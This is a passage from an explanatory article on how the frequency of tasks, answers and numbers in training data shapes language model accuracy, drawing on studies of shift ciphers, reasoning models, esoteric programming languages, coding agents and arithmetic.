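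### Separating the task from the answer

McCoy and colleagues used the same answers when they compared shifts. They also varied the answers while keeping the shift at rot-13, using their sets of ordinary, altered and scrambled sentences. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the scrambled ones. All three sets look like gibberish when encoded, and GPT-2 gave the encoded versions similar probabilities, so the questions were about equally unfamiliar.

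GPT-4 showed the same effect on other tasks that have only one correct answer.

| Task | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is a scrambled sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The effect was much smaller for acronyms, where GPT-4 scored 76% when the letters spelled a common word and 67% when they spelled a rare one. Claude 3 showed no significant difference on that task. GPT-4 also counted more accurately when the answer was a common number such as 30 than when it was a rarer one such as 29.

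Scrambled sentences are so odd that models might fail on them for reasons other than low probability. To check, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence and kept the grammar intact. One coded message contained the phrase "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". In another, a plan to collaborate with otters became a plan to collaborate with others. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the familiar sentence more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues expect people would often do the same. This tendency is useful for correcting typing errors, and a test with only ordinary sentences would not reveal it.

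Rot-13 also allows a comparison between two tasks that follow the same rule. Moving a letter 13 places forward in the 26-letter alphabet gives the same result as moving it 13 places back, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 nevertheless decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. The letter mapping cannot explain this gap, but the tasks do differ in their output, which is English when decoding and gibberish when encoding. People may also ask for rot-13 to be decoded more often than encoded, so training frequency could contribute.

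How common the question is matters less, as the Bayesian argument predicts. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences and 11% of scrambled ones into rot-13, which suggests that it had partly memorised the coded forms of particular words. How common the question was had no significant effect when GPT-4 reversed sentences, encoded Pig Latin or formed acronyms. The effect was large only for birthdays, where GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned.

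### Memory, familiar answers and miscounting

These experiments required immediate answers. When McCoy and colleagues let GPT-4 work through the ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose but still peaked at the common shifts. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) studied this step-by-step reasoning. It used seven-letter words made of two tokens, sorted into five groups by probability, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 decoded 100 words from each group under all 25 shifts, writing one letter at a time before giving its final answer. Its accuracy averaged 32%, whereas it scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly.

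The study considers three influences on accuracy, and each predicts a different curve. If GPT-4 has memorised common ciphers, accuracy should peak at rot-13. If it favours familiar answers, common words should score higher than nonsense. And if it miscounts, accuracy should fall as the number of places to count increases. A decoder can go either way round the alphabet, so this number is

steps per letter = min(n, 26 − n)

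The number of steps per letter rises to 13 and then falls again, since moving 25 letters back is the same as moving one forward. Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of error (an invented figure). A model would then decode a seven-letter word correctly 97% of the time under rot-1 or rot-25, 66% under rot-12 and 63% under rot-13. So rot-13 should be the worst shift if errors come from miscounting, but unusually good if the model has memorised it. This makes the cipher more informative than most tasks, in which the common version is also the easy one.

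GPT-4's results showed all three patterns. Accuracy fell from rot-1 to rot-12, jumped at rot-13, and recovered towards rot-25. Common words did much better than nonsense. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, in its version with 405 billion parameters, followed similar trends. To separate the influences, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a regression to GPT-4's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × log P(input) + b₂ × log P(output) + b₃ × frequency in C4 + b₄ × n + b₅ × min(n, 26 − n)

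Every predictor except the probability of the input had a significant effect, with p-values below 10<sup>−15</sup>. These p-values are weaker evidence than they appear, because the regression used 12,500 answers and the same words recurred under every shift. Rot-1 and rot-3 are both common and easy, so the frequency term, and with it the case for memorisation, depends mainly on rot-13, as Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge.

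Stronger evidence comes from comparing the letters GPT-4 wrote down with its final answers, which did not always match them. The table shows the outcomes for 100 common words and 100 nonsense words under a rare shift and under rot-13.

| Letters written down | Final answer | rot-4, common | rot-4, nonsense | rot-13, common | rot-13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
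| Right | Wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

With common words, GPT-4 wrote the right letters less often under rot-13 than under rot-4 (16 times against 26) but gave the right answer more often (70 times against 53). Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that under rot-13 it could either use the letters it had written or go straight from the coded word to a memorised solution, while under rot-4 it could only use the letters.

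A preference for familiar words can explain many of the repairs in the common-word columns, since a model that has written S, T, A, Z may well finish with "stay". It can't explain the repairs to nonsense words, where the right answer is no more familiar than the wrong one. GPT-4 recovered 19 nonsense words from faulty letters under rot-13 and just one under rot-4. The faulty letters under rot-13 may have been closer to correct and so easier to repair, but this difference is still the clearest sign in the study that GPT-4 learned something specifically about rot-13.

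If a model has had plenty of practice at a task, the familiarity of the answer should matter less. In the table, going from nonsense to common words multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 13 under rot-4 and by about 7 under rot-13. The effect was smaller for rot-13, as expected, but with 100 words in each group the difference could easily be chance.

GPT-4 had not simply memorised its answers, though. Under shifts of 20 to 23, many of its wrong letters came from confusing forward and backward shifts. One can decode rot-21, for example, by moving each letter 21 places back or 5 forward, but GPT-4 sometimes moved letters 5 places back. Retrieving stored answers would not explain that mistake, which looks more like an error in calculation.

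When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, turning the same shifts into ordinary arithmetic, GPT-4 was almost perfect. It could therefore do the calculation but had difficulty applying it to letters. Giving each letter's alphabet position in the prompt raised accuracy on the original task, but the peak at rot-13 remained. GPT-4 also had to write out the letters to do well. When the prompt told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy dropped to about the level of direct answers.

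### Random strings

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used shift ciphers to address a different worry, that models have seen a benchmark's questions during training. Anyone can generate endless new cipher questions, and a random string is unlikely to have appeared anywhere before. Musawi and Lu tested several models on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of random strings, under shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Only GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, had much success. The table gives its decoding accuracy when the prompt left it free to write out its working.

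| Text | rot-3 | rot-6 | rot-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Random strings | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Rot-3 is the most common of these shifts, but GPT-4o did better on it than on the others only with English words. Musawi and Lu take this to mean that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of ordinary words, as a reader of many cipher tutorials might learn that "wkh" is "the". Its accuracy on individual characters fits this account. Under rot-3, it got each of the first three characters of English words right at least 98% of the time, but its accuracy on random strings fell from 94% on the first character to 76% on the third.

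The comparison of shifts is weaker evidence than the peak at rot-13. Larger shifts need more counting, so miscounting would also produce a decline from rot-3 to rot-9. The benchmark leaves out rot-13, the only shift for which the two explanations predict different results. With 25 texts in each cell, the differences among the random strings could be noise. The gap between English words and random strings under rot-3 is far too large to be noise, but output probability would explain it even without memorised words.

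Musawi and Lu also found that GPT-4o could give the cipher's rule without reliably applying it. When they asked for a table of letter pairs followed by the answer, nearly all of its tables were in a valid format and every valid table was correct, but only 2% of its answers under rot-9 were right. It also wrote working code for the cipher every time. Like the near-perfect scores on the number version, these results suggest that a low score on a rare shift does not mean the model lacks the rule.

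Reasoning did not reliably remove the bias toward familiar text. QwQ-32B, an early open-weight reasoning model, repeatedly flagged the random strings it had decoded as possibly wrong because they were not English, and ran out of tokens before answering.

Random strings can also directly measure a model's preference for particular shifts. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes such a design for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, two families of open-weight models. The model receives random letters and has to choose which shift produced them. Since the letters contain no message, every shift is equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model. A preference for 13 and 3 would show the influence of training frequency, and a ceiling effect could not hide it because there are no right or wrong answers.

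### From GPT-4 to later models

By 2025 the advantage of rot-13 varied a good deal between models. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on nine kinds of encryption, including rot-13 and Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. The prompts did not name the cipher, so the models had to work out the rule from three examples. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 38% of the rot-13 problems and 3% of the Atbash ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 83% and 75%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 60% of the rot-13 problems and 79% of the Atbash ones, so the popularity of rot-13 did not decide its results. However, Atbash is not a shift cipher like rot-13, and *CipherBank* did not measure how common it is, so the two are not matched common and rare versions of the same task.

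*Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method that automatically generates instructions for a task. On shift ciphers, the method improved accuracy more for uncommon shifts than for common ones, possibly because the instructions spelled out what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. Some of the disadvantage of rare shifts may therefore come from misapplying a procedure the model has already learned, a problem that a prompt can correct without new training.

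Rot-13 has become easy for ordinary chat models. In April 2026, the programming site Invent with Python (2026) showed models from OpenAI and DeepSeek reading and replying to a short rot-13 message that didn't mention a cipher. This is a single message in the most common cipher, so it doesn't show how well models handle rot-12. But comparing the two on short, ordinary sentences could now run into a ceiling effect, so long messages or nonsense words would make a better test.

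## What reasoning and tools do to the frequency effect

How often a task appeared in training should matter less when a model can write out its reasoning or run programs, because it can then turn an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones.

### Breaking a rare task into common steps

Suppose a model has to decode a message in rot-12. If it answers immediately, it has to convert the coded sentence to plain text in one step, and its training data contained few examples of that step. If it reasons first, it can number each letter, subtract 12 and turn the result back into a letter. Each of these smaller steps is common in ordinary text, even though rot-12 is rare. The model then only has to copy out the letters it has found. In terms of the Bayesian argument, its estimates of fit are much sharper for each small step than for the whole sentence, so the model is less likely to give a familiar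 wrong answer.

Small error rates can still add up over a long message. Suppose that errors are independent and that each step succeeds 99.9% of the time under rot-13 and 99.5% under rot-12 (invented figures). At three steps per letter, the model decodes a seven-letter word correctly 98% of the time under rot-13 and 90% under rot-12. For a sentence of 50 letters, the figures are 86% and 47%. If the model checks its work and repairs nine errors in ten, the gap for that sentence narrows to 98.5% under rot-13 and 93% under rot-12.

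*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why some of the frequency effect might remain. The reasoning is generated text, so the usual preference for probable text applies at every step. And if a model considers several lines of reasoning, it may choose the one whose answer looks most plausible. Choosing this way would fix many real mistakes, but it would also change a correct "owl" into the more common "own".

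Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is more sceptical. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he suggests that reasoning models mostly perform "approximate retrieval". On this view, the written steps work like mumbling to jog one's memory, making it easier for the model to produce something that resembles the worked solutions in its training data. Rare variants would still be at a disadvantage, because few worked solutions resemble them. In support of this view, his laboratory found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when incorrect or irrelevant steps replaced its correct ones.

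Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. It can't have retrieved a finished solution, but it may have combined familiar steps in a new way, so we can't tell from this success how much their familiarity matters. Matched pairs of common and rare tasks test that more directly.

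### OpenAI's o1 on common and rare variants

McCoy, Yao and their colleagues gave o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, five of the pairs they had used on GPT-4: decoding shift ciphers, encoding Pig Latin, forming acronyms, applying a formula and sorting words. They used the September 2024 preview version and left out the tasks with the most examples because o1 was expensive to run.

o1 scored about the same on the common and rare variants of every task, which none of the older models had done. Most of o1's improvement came on the rare variants. When it formed acronyms from second letters, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3%, it got 99.9% right, compared with 100% for first letters.

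Scores this high could hide a frequency effect, so the team made two of the tasks harder. In the first, every word in the list to be sorted began with "i", which forced o1 to compare at least the second letters. o1 did substantially better at sorting these words in alphabetical order than in reverse. This suggests a frequency effect, but the harder test had no control like the one in the GPT-4 tests, where the models sorted numbers in both directions. Sorting in reverse may be more difficult in itself when the words are so similar.

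The second test compared rot-12 with rot-13 on messages of high, medium and low probability. o1 did about equally well on both ciphers when the message was probable text, but better on rot-13 when it was not. The amount of counting can't explain this gap, since rot-12 needs slightly less. But the gap may not be due to frequency either, because shifting a letter in the wrong direction still gives the right answer under rot-13 and a wrong one under rot-12. o1 would probably correct a whole message that came out as gibberish, but it might leave a few wrongly shifted letters uncorrected, especially in an improbable sentence. Comparing rot-3 with rot-2 would avoid this problem, because shifting in the wrong direction gives a wrong letter in both, and rot-2, the rarer cipher, needs less counting.

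Output probability had a clearer effect on o1 than task frequency did. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. It also tended to do better on more probable outputs when decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists of words and swapping articles. This would be expected if reasoning helps mainly by breaking an unfamiliar task into familiar steps, since those steps don't make an improbable answer more probable.

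### Reasoning tokens as a measure of effort

A model may need more reasoning for one variant of a task than for another, even when it gets both right. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden but reported its length in tokens. For shift ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare variant than on the common one, although its accuracy was almost identical. For Pig Latin, formulas and sorting, the token counts were also nearly the same. o1 tended to use more tokens for improbable answers than for probable ones on all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues tested this.

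Longer reasoning doesn't always mean that the task was less familiar. A model may need to spell out a word to find its second letter, while the first letter is often obvious, so the acronym result could reflect the number of steps in the task. The cipher result is better evidence of a familiarity effect, since decoding takes the same steps under rot-12 and rot-13. The formula result also fits an explanation based on steps, because calculating the temperature formula takes about as much text as calculating the rare one. The equal token counts suggest that o1 worked out both answers rather than recalling common temperatures.

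Token counts are also noisy because models write a lot of unnecessary text. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps of open-source models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. A difference in length may therefore partly reflect verbosity. Comparing the same model on many matched items is still useful, particularly if the researcher includes only correct answers, so that long failed attempts do not distort the result.

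### Reasoning models on all 25 shifts

*Strategy-Induct* reports results for later reasoning models on all 25 shift ciphers. It tested 25 words per shift, 625 in total, all from the most probable of Prabhakar and colleagues' five groups of words. The table shows how the models did when the prompt briefly described the task and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The first two are ordinary chat models. o3-mini is a small OpenAI reasoning model, and its settings refer to its level of effort.

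| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 625 words | Average errors per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% | 349 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 128 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.0% | 125 | 5.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 93.6% | 40 | 1.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 97.4% | 16 | 0.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.4% | 10 | 0.4 |

With high effort, o3-mini made only ten mistakes across all the shifts. That is less than half a mistake per shift on average, so even zero mistakes under rot-13 wouldn't show that rot-13 was easier for it. The test also used the kind of words on which o1 had shown no gap between rot-12 and rot-13. These results show that reasoning models can decode rare shifts, but not whether they still find rot-13 easier.

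For individual shifts, the study reports only how much its generated instructions changed accuracy, not the accuracy itself. The larger gains on uncommon shifts came from the chat models. Among the reasoning models, mainly the weaker ones benefited. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose to 86.9% and o3-mini with low effort to 96.8%, while o3-mini with high effort stayed at 98.4%. The stronger models may have worked out the procedure themselves.

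The new instructions made Llama 3.1 405B better at rot-10 but GPT-4o worse, because GPT-4o often got the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet wrong. These changes were unrelated to rot-10's frequency, so it would be safer to compare rot-13 with several neighbouring shifts than with rot-12 alone. A prompt that asked o3-mini to choose a strategy first reduced its score to 25% at high effort, which the researchers attribute to answers in the wrong format. If rare tasks lead to more badly formatted answers, an automatic scorer could also record a frequency effect where the model had solved the problem.

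### Letter counting reaches the ceiling

Counting the letters in a word used to be a well-known weakness of language models, and "How many r's are in strawberry?" became the standard example. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* to check the reasoning settings of six models before a study of online shopping. They asked each model five questions, 100 times each, with reasoning off and again with reasoning set to high. Two questions were about "raspberry" and three about invented words such as "waspbewwy".

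Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. All 20 remaining errors, out of 3,000 answers, came from GPT-5.4 mini. Of the 30 combinations of model and question, 18 scored 100% under both settings, so they couldn't show any effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no mistakes under either setting.

Even without reasoning, the results do not show a clear advantage for the real word. The models counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the w's in "waspbewwy" and 89% for the b's in "baspbebbby". GPT-5.4 never got "waspbewwy" right but was correct 99 times out of 100 on "laspbelly", which is just as unfamiliar. Asking the same question 100 times gives a precise score for that question, but three invented words are too few to support much of a conclusion about rare words in general. Halimeh and colleagues also did not design the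 questions as matched pairs, and the letters and correct counts differ.

With reasoning turned off, the two Claude models still worked in steps in their visible answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 spelled out the word in every answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 87% of them, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 5%. To test immediate answers, a researcher would have to limit the length of the answer as well as turn reasoning off.

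Comparing effort across models by token count is risky. With reasoning on, the median was 88.5 reasoning tokens for GPT-5.4, 65 for GPT-5.4 mini and 278 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini used the fewest tokens and made the most mistakes, so short reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a task was easy. Anthropic did not report reasoning tokens separately, so its models can't be compared this way.

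### The same problems in rare programming languages

Reasoning models have scored far below the maximum on some programming tasks. Sharma and Chopra divided the 80 *EsoLang-Bench* problems equally into four levels of difficulty. The easy ones include adding two numbers, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all six tests for its problem.

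The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the five obscure languages, the highest score was 11.2%, or nine problems out of 80. The table shows the best result for each language across all models and all five prompting methods, along with the number of public GitHub projects tagged with the language's name as of May 2026.

| Language | What a program consists of | Tagged projects | Best score |
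|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that change numbers on a tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, read in changing directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Combinations of a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

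Python had about 340 times as many projects as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. The models solved only easy problems in the obscure languages. The prompt included the full documentation of each language, and adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result when it could see its program's output and revise the program up to five times.

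### Rare languages or hard languages?

The gap between Python and the obscure languages is far larger than any error in the proxy could explain, but the awkward design of these languages, rather than their rarity in training data, could explain it. Sharma and Chopra call the exotic syntax a more important source of difficulty than scarce training data when they describe the benchmark, but they argue in an appendix that the results point to scarcity as the main factor.

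Besides AI's achievements in mathematics, *EsoLang-Bench* offers two arguments for this. The first is that frontier models remain accurate in Rust and other mainstream languages that are less common than Python. This suggests that moderate rarity does little harm, but Rust was not designed to be awkward, so it is weak evidence about languages that were. The second argument is that difficulty normally lowers performance gradually. In a test of whether models can recognise convex functions, for example, the score fell from close to 1 for simple formulas to about 0.2 for formulas with 100 nested parts. In the obscure languages, however, success stopped abruptly above the easy level. But *EsoLang-Bench* gives a program that passes five tests out of six a score of zero, and a rule like that can make a gradual decline look abrupt.

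They also point to the kinds of mistakes the models made. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually ran but gave wrong results, while 70% to 100% of its attempts in the other three languages failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to the greater scarcity of those three languages, but their own counts do not quite fit, because Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98. The models also did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many tagged projects. A simple explanation is that Befunge-98 has commands for reading and printing whole numbers, while a Brainfuck program has to handle numbers digit by digit.

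Whitespace may be the best evidence for a lack of practice. Even when the prompt told them to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks, the models kept adding visible characters, such as the marks that normally surround code in a chat. Sharma and Chopra checked that the tokenizers could represent valid Whitespace programs, so the tokenizers did not cause the failure. A habit from common text seems to have overridden the instruction, although that habit may come from post-training, where chat models get a lot of practice presenting code this way.

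A cleaner test would change only the language's familiarity, for example by assigning new symbols to Brainfuck's eight commands. Programs in this dialect would be as long and awkward as before, but no model would have seen any. If the new symbols split into tokens in the same way as the old ones, a lower score in the dialect than in standard Brainfuck would be good evidence of a frequency effect.

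### Agents that write programs to write programs

McCoy and colleagues suggested that models might overcome their bias towards probable text by handing work to components that lack this bias, such as a module that runs Python code. For example, a short program can decode the shift cipher rot-12 as reliably as rot-13, so a model that writes and runs one should be equally accurate on both, even if it would not be without the program.

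In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models these advantages on the *EsoLang-Bench* problems. They tested six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could test its programs without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow.

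The first row of the table gives the approximate number of files in each language per ten million Python files in an open collection of code. The other rows show the percentage of problems solved.

| | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files per ten million in Python | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% |
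| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. In the earlier benchmark it had solved at most five in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace. Results from two further runs of each agent never differed by more than two problems in any language.

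The strongest agents often avoided writing the obscure language directly and instead wrote Python programs that generated the code, a technique called *metaprogramming*. In Brainfuck, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three solutions directly. Its 1,884-character program for adding two integers, also written directly, failed. It then wrote Python tools that tracked the tape and used them to generate a 24,500-character program, which passed every test. It used the same tools for later problems. A shorter solution probably exists, but Python can add two integers in a single line, so the comparison between the two languages is very unequal.

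To find out how much this technique mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned it for the two best agents. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems to 29 and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The ban removed the agents' command-line access, so the drop may partly reflect the loss of its other uses. Still, GPT-5.4 had solved only five Brainfuck problems before, so even its handwritten Brainfuck was much better than the original benchmark suggested.

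Working tools helped Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini much more than written advice about metaprogramming. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without guidance based on Opus 4.6's approach, but 64 when the team added a small library of Python tools that contained no solutions to the problems. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 problems to 8 with the guidance and 53 with the library. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library.

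These results weaken the simplest frequency explanation. Sonnet 4.6 solved five times as many problems in one condition as in the other, although its training was the same in both. The scores also don't follow the frequencies of the languages, whether measured by GitHub tags or by file counts. Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages but was the hardest, or tied for hardest, for five of the six agents. Whitespace was the easiest for all six, probably because a short program can translate named instructions into spaces and tabs. The tags and file counts broadly agree on which languages are rarer but disagree about the scale. Brainfuck is 340 times rarer than Python according to the tags and about 100,000 times rarer according to the file counts.

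Frequency may still matter less directly, because the agents did the difficult part of the work in a language they knew well. That language did not have to be Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it had to generate Brainfuck with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Opus 4.6 solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, compared with 64 with Python. A frequency effect would predict Opus 4.6's lower figure for Rust, which is less common than the other two languages, but with 80 problems the difference could easily be chance, and Rust is also stricter to write.

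Having to build tools could count as extra work caused by a language's unfamiliarity, but reasoning tokens on individual problems are a poor measure of that work, because an agent that has built its tools can solve the next problem with little further reasoning. Sharma and colleagues found that on the first 20 Brainfuck problems, Opus 4.6 solved more than Sonnet 4.6 with fewer tokens because it found a reusable method sooner. They compared the Claude models with each other, not common languages with rare ones. Measuring the extra work a rare language requires would take the total number of tokens for a whole series of problems, in that language and in an equally awkward common one, and it is difficult to think of a common language as awkward as Brainfuck.

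## Common and rare numbers

Numbers are useful for testing frequency effects because the same procedure applies to all of them, while some occur far more often than others. Multiplying by 23 takes the same steps as multiplying by 24. Counting 29 letters takes one step fewer than counting 30, but 30 is much more common in text because people like round numbers. However, small numbers are both more common and easier to calculate with, so comparing common numbers with rare ones can amount to comparing small numbers with large ones.

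### Arithmetic in a model with a public corpus

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They counted every whole number of up to six digits in its training corpus, the Pile. They then had GPT-J multiply and add pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. The prompt contained a few solved examples, and the model answered immediately. They also had it convert units of time, such as minutes to seconds.

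The measure is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. The table ranks the first number in each multiplication or addition problem by how often it occurs, and the number in each conversion by how often it occurs within five words of the unit.

| Task | Accuracy with 2 examples | Gap | Accuracy with 16 examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
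| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 88.6% | 16.4 points |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5% | 62.5 points | 58.4% | 82.7 points |
| Years to months | 21.8% | 58.0 points | 56.7% | 58.7 points |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 points | 100% | 0 points |

The gaps for conversions are imprecise because each compares only about ten common numbers with about ten rare ones. The gap for multiplication is very large, even though the "rare" numbers in that test occurred millions of times in the Pile. GPT-J had therefore seen all of them often, but it had probably seen less arithmetic with some than with others. Consistent with this, the gap with two examples grew to 89.9 points when the researchers counted how often the first number occurred near the correct answer.

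In another version, the researchers replaced the word "times" with "#", so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised its accuracy from 3% to 11% but widened the gap between common and rare numbers from 14 points to 40, so the extra examples helped mainly with common numbers.

The size of the numbers could also explain the difference in accuracy. Multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, and 2 and 10 are also more common. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed such factors. Their best evidence against this explanation is that GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, which are nearly the same size. But 24 may still be slightly easier because it has more divisors and appears in more multiplication tables. A regression that included the size of both numbers in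 each problem would separate frequency from difficulty better than comparing the most and least common tenths.

The study undermines one common argument against memorisation. OpenAI's researchers argued that GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums in their test, because few of those exact sums occurred in its training data. In GPT-J, the training-data frequency of a single number in a sum was enough to predict accuracy, so a search for exact sums can miss a frequency effect.

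*Pythia* (2023), which presents a family of open models of different sizes, repeated this kind of analysis at several points during training, each time counting only the text the model had seen so far. The link between number frequency and arithmetic accuracy emerged only in the larger models. Razeghi and colleagues likewise found a weaker link in two models smaller than GPT-J. Those two models could solve little beyond problems with common numbers.

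There isn't enough evidence to conclude that the link between frequency and accuracy keeps growing with model size. The smaller models may have got too little right to show much of a gap between common and rare numbers, and a ceiling effect could hide a gap in GPT-J's conversion of decades to years. Two-digit multiplication is probably now too easy to reveal a gap in frontier models.

### No clear advantage in comparing numbers

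A study of a different kind of model found no consistent benefit from frequency. Text embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that search software can find texts with similar meanings. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of these models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two possible answers, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake, and a model was right if its vector for the question was closer to its vector for the correct answer than to its vector for the wrong one.

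The researchers judged how common a number is by the length of its stored vector, without counting numbers in any training data. Earlier findings showed that frequent tokens tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. By this measure, 1 and 2 are common, and so are 1800 and 2000, probably because they are years. The models did not do consistently better on the half of the numbers with shorter vectors.

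This is weak evidence against a frequency effect, because the models averaged only 54% when guessing would give 50%. Scores that close to chance left little room for a difference between the two halves, and a noisy proxy would have shrunk any difference further. Deng and colleagues conclude that adding more numbers to the training data is unlikely to help much. Their results fit that conclusion but would also fit a moderate frequency effect in models that handle numbers better.

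### When the answer is a familiar number

Frequency can also affect which number a model gives as its answer. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 had to count the letters in two strings, one with 30 letters and the other with 29. It answered 30 for both.

The Bayesian argument explains both answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-4's estimate of fit for the second string was 0.5 for 29 and 0.3 for 30, and that 30 is three times as common in text. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.5 for 29 and 0.9 for 30, so GPT-4 would wrongly answer 30. Such errors should occur mostly between numbers that are close together, since even a rough estimate of the length would give a distant number a very poor fit.

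Accuracy alone exaggerates how well a model counts to a round number. Imagine a model that has lost count completely and answers 30 for every string of 25 to 35 letters. It would score 100% at 30 and 0% at 29, although it knows no more about one string than about the other. A better measure is

advantage of 30 = P(answers 30 | 30 letters) − P(answers 30 | 29 or 31 letters)

For the imaginary model, this is zero. Its preference for 30 could still come from training frequency, but it would be a preference for that answer rather than greater skill at counting to 30.

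Single digits differ in frequency too. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers in many natural collections that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model. They then wrote seven sets of arithmetic problems in which all ten digits were equally common in the correct answers, so any preference for a digit had to come from the model.

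All the open models tested produced too many small digits. Mistral-7B, for example, wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time instead of 10%. The skew was stronger in the first wrong digit of its incorrect answers, which closely followed Benford's law. However, the results of multiplications also tend to follow Benford's law, so a model with no preference for small digits might produce some of the same skew when it multiplied wrongly.

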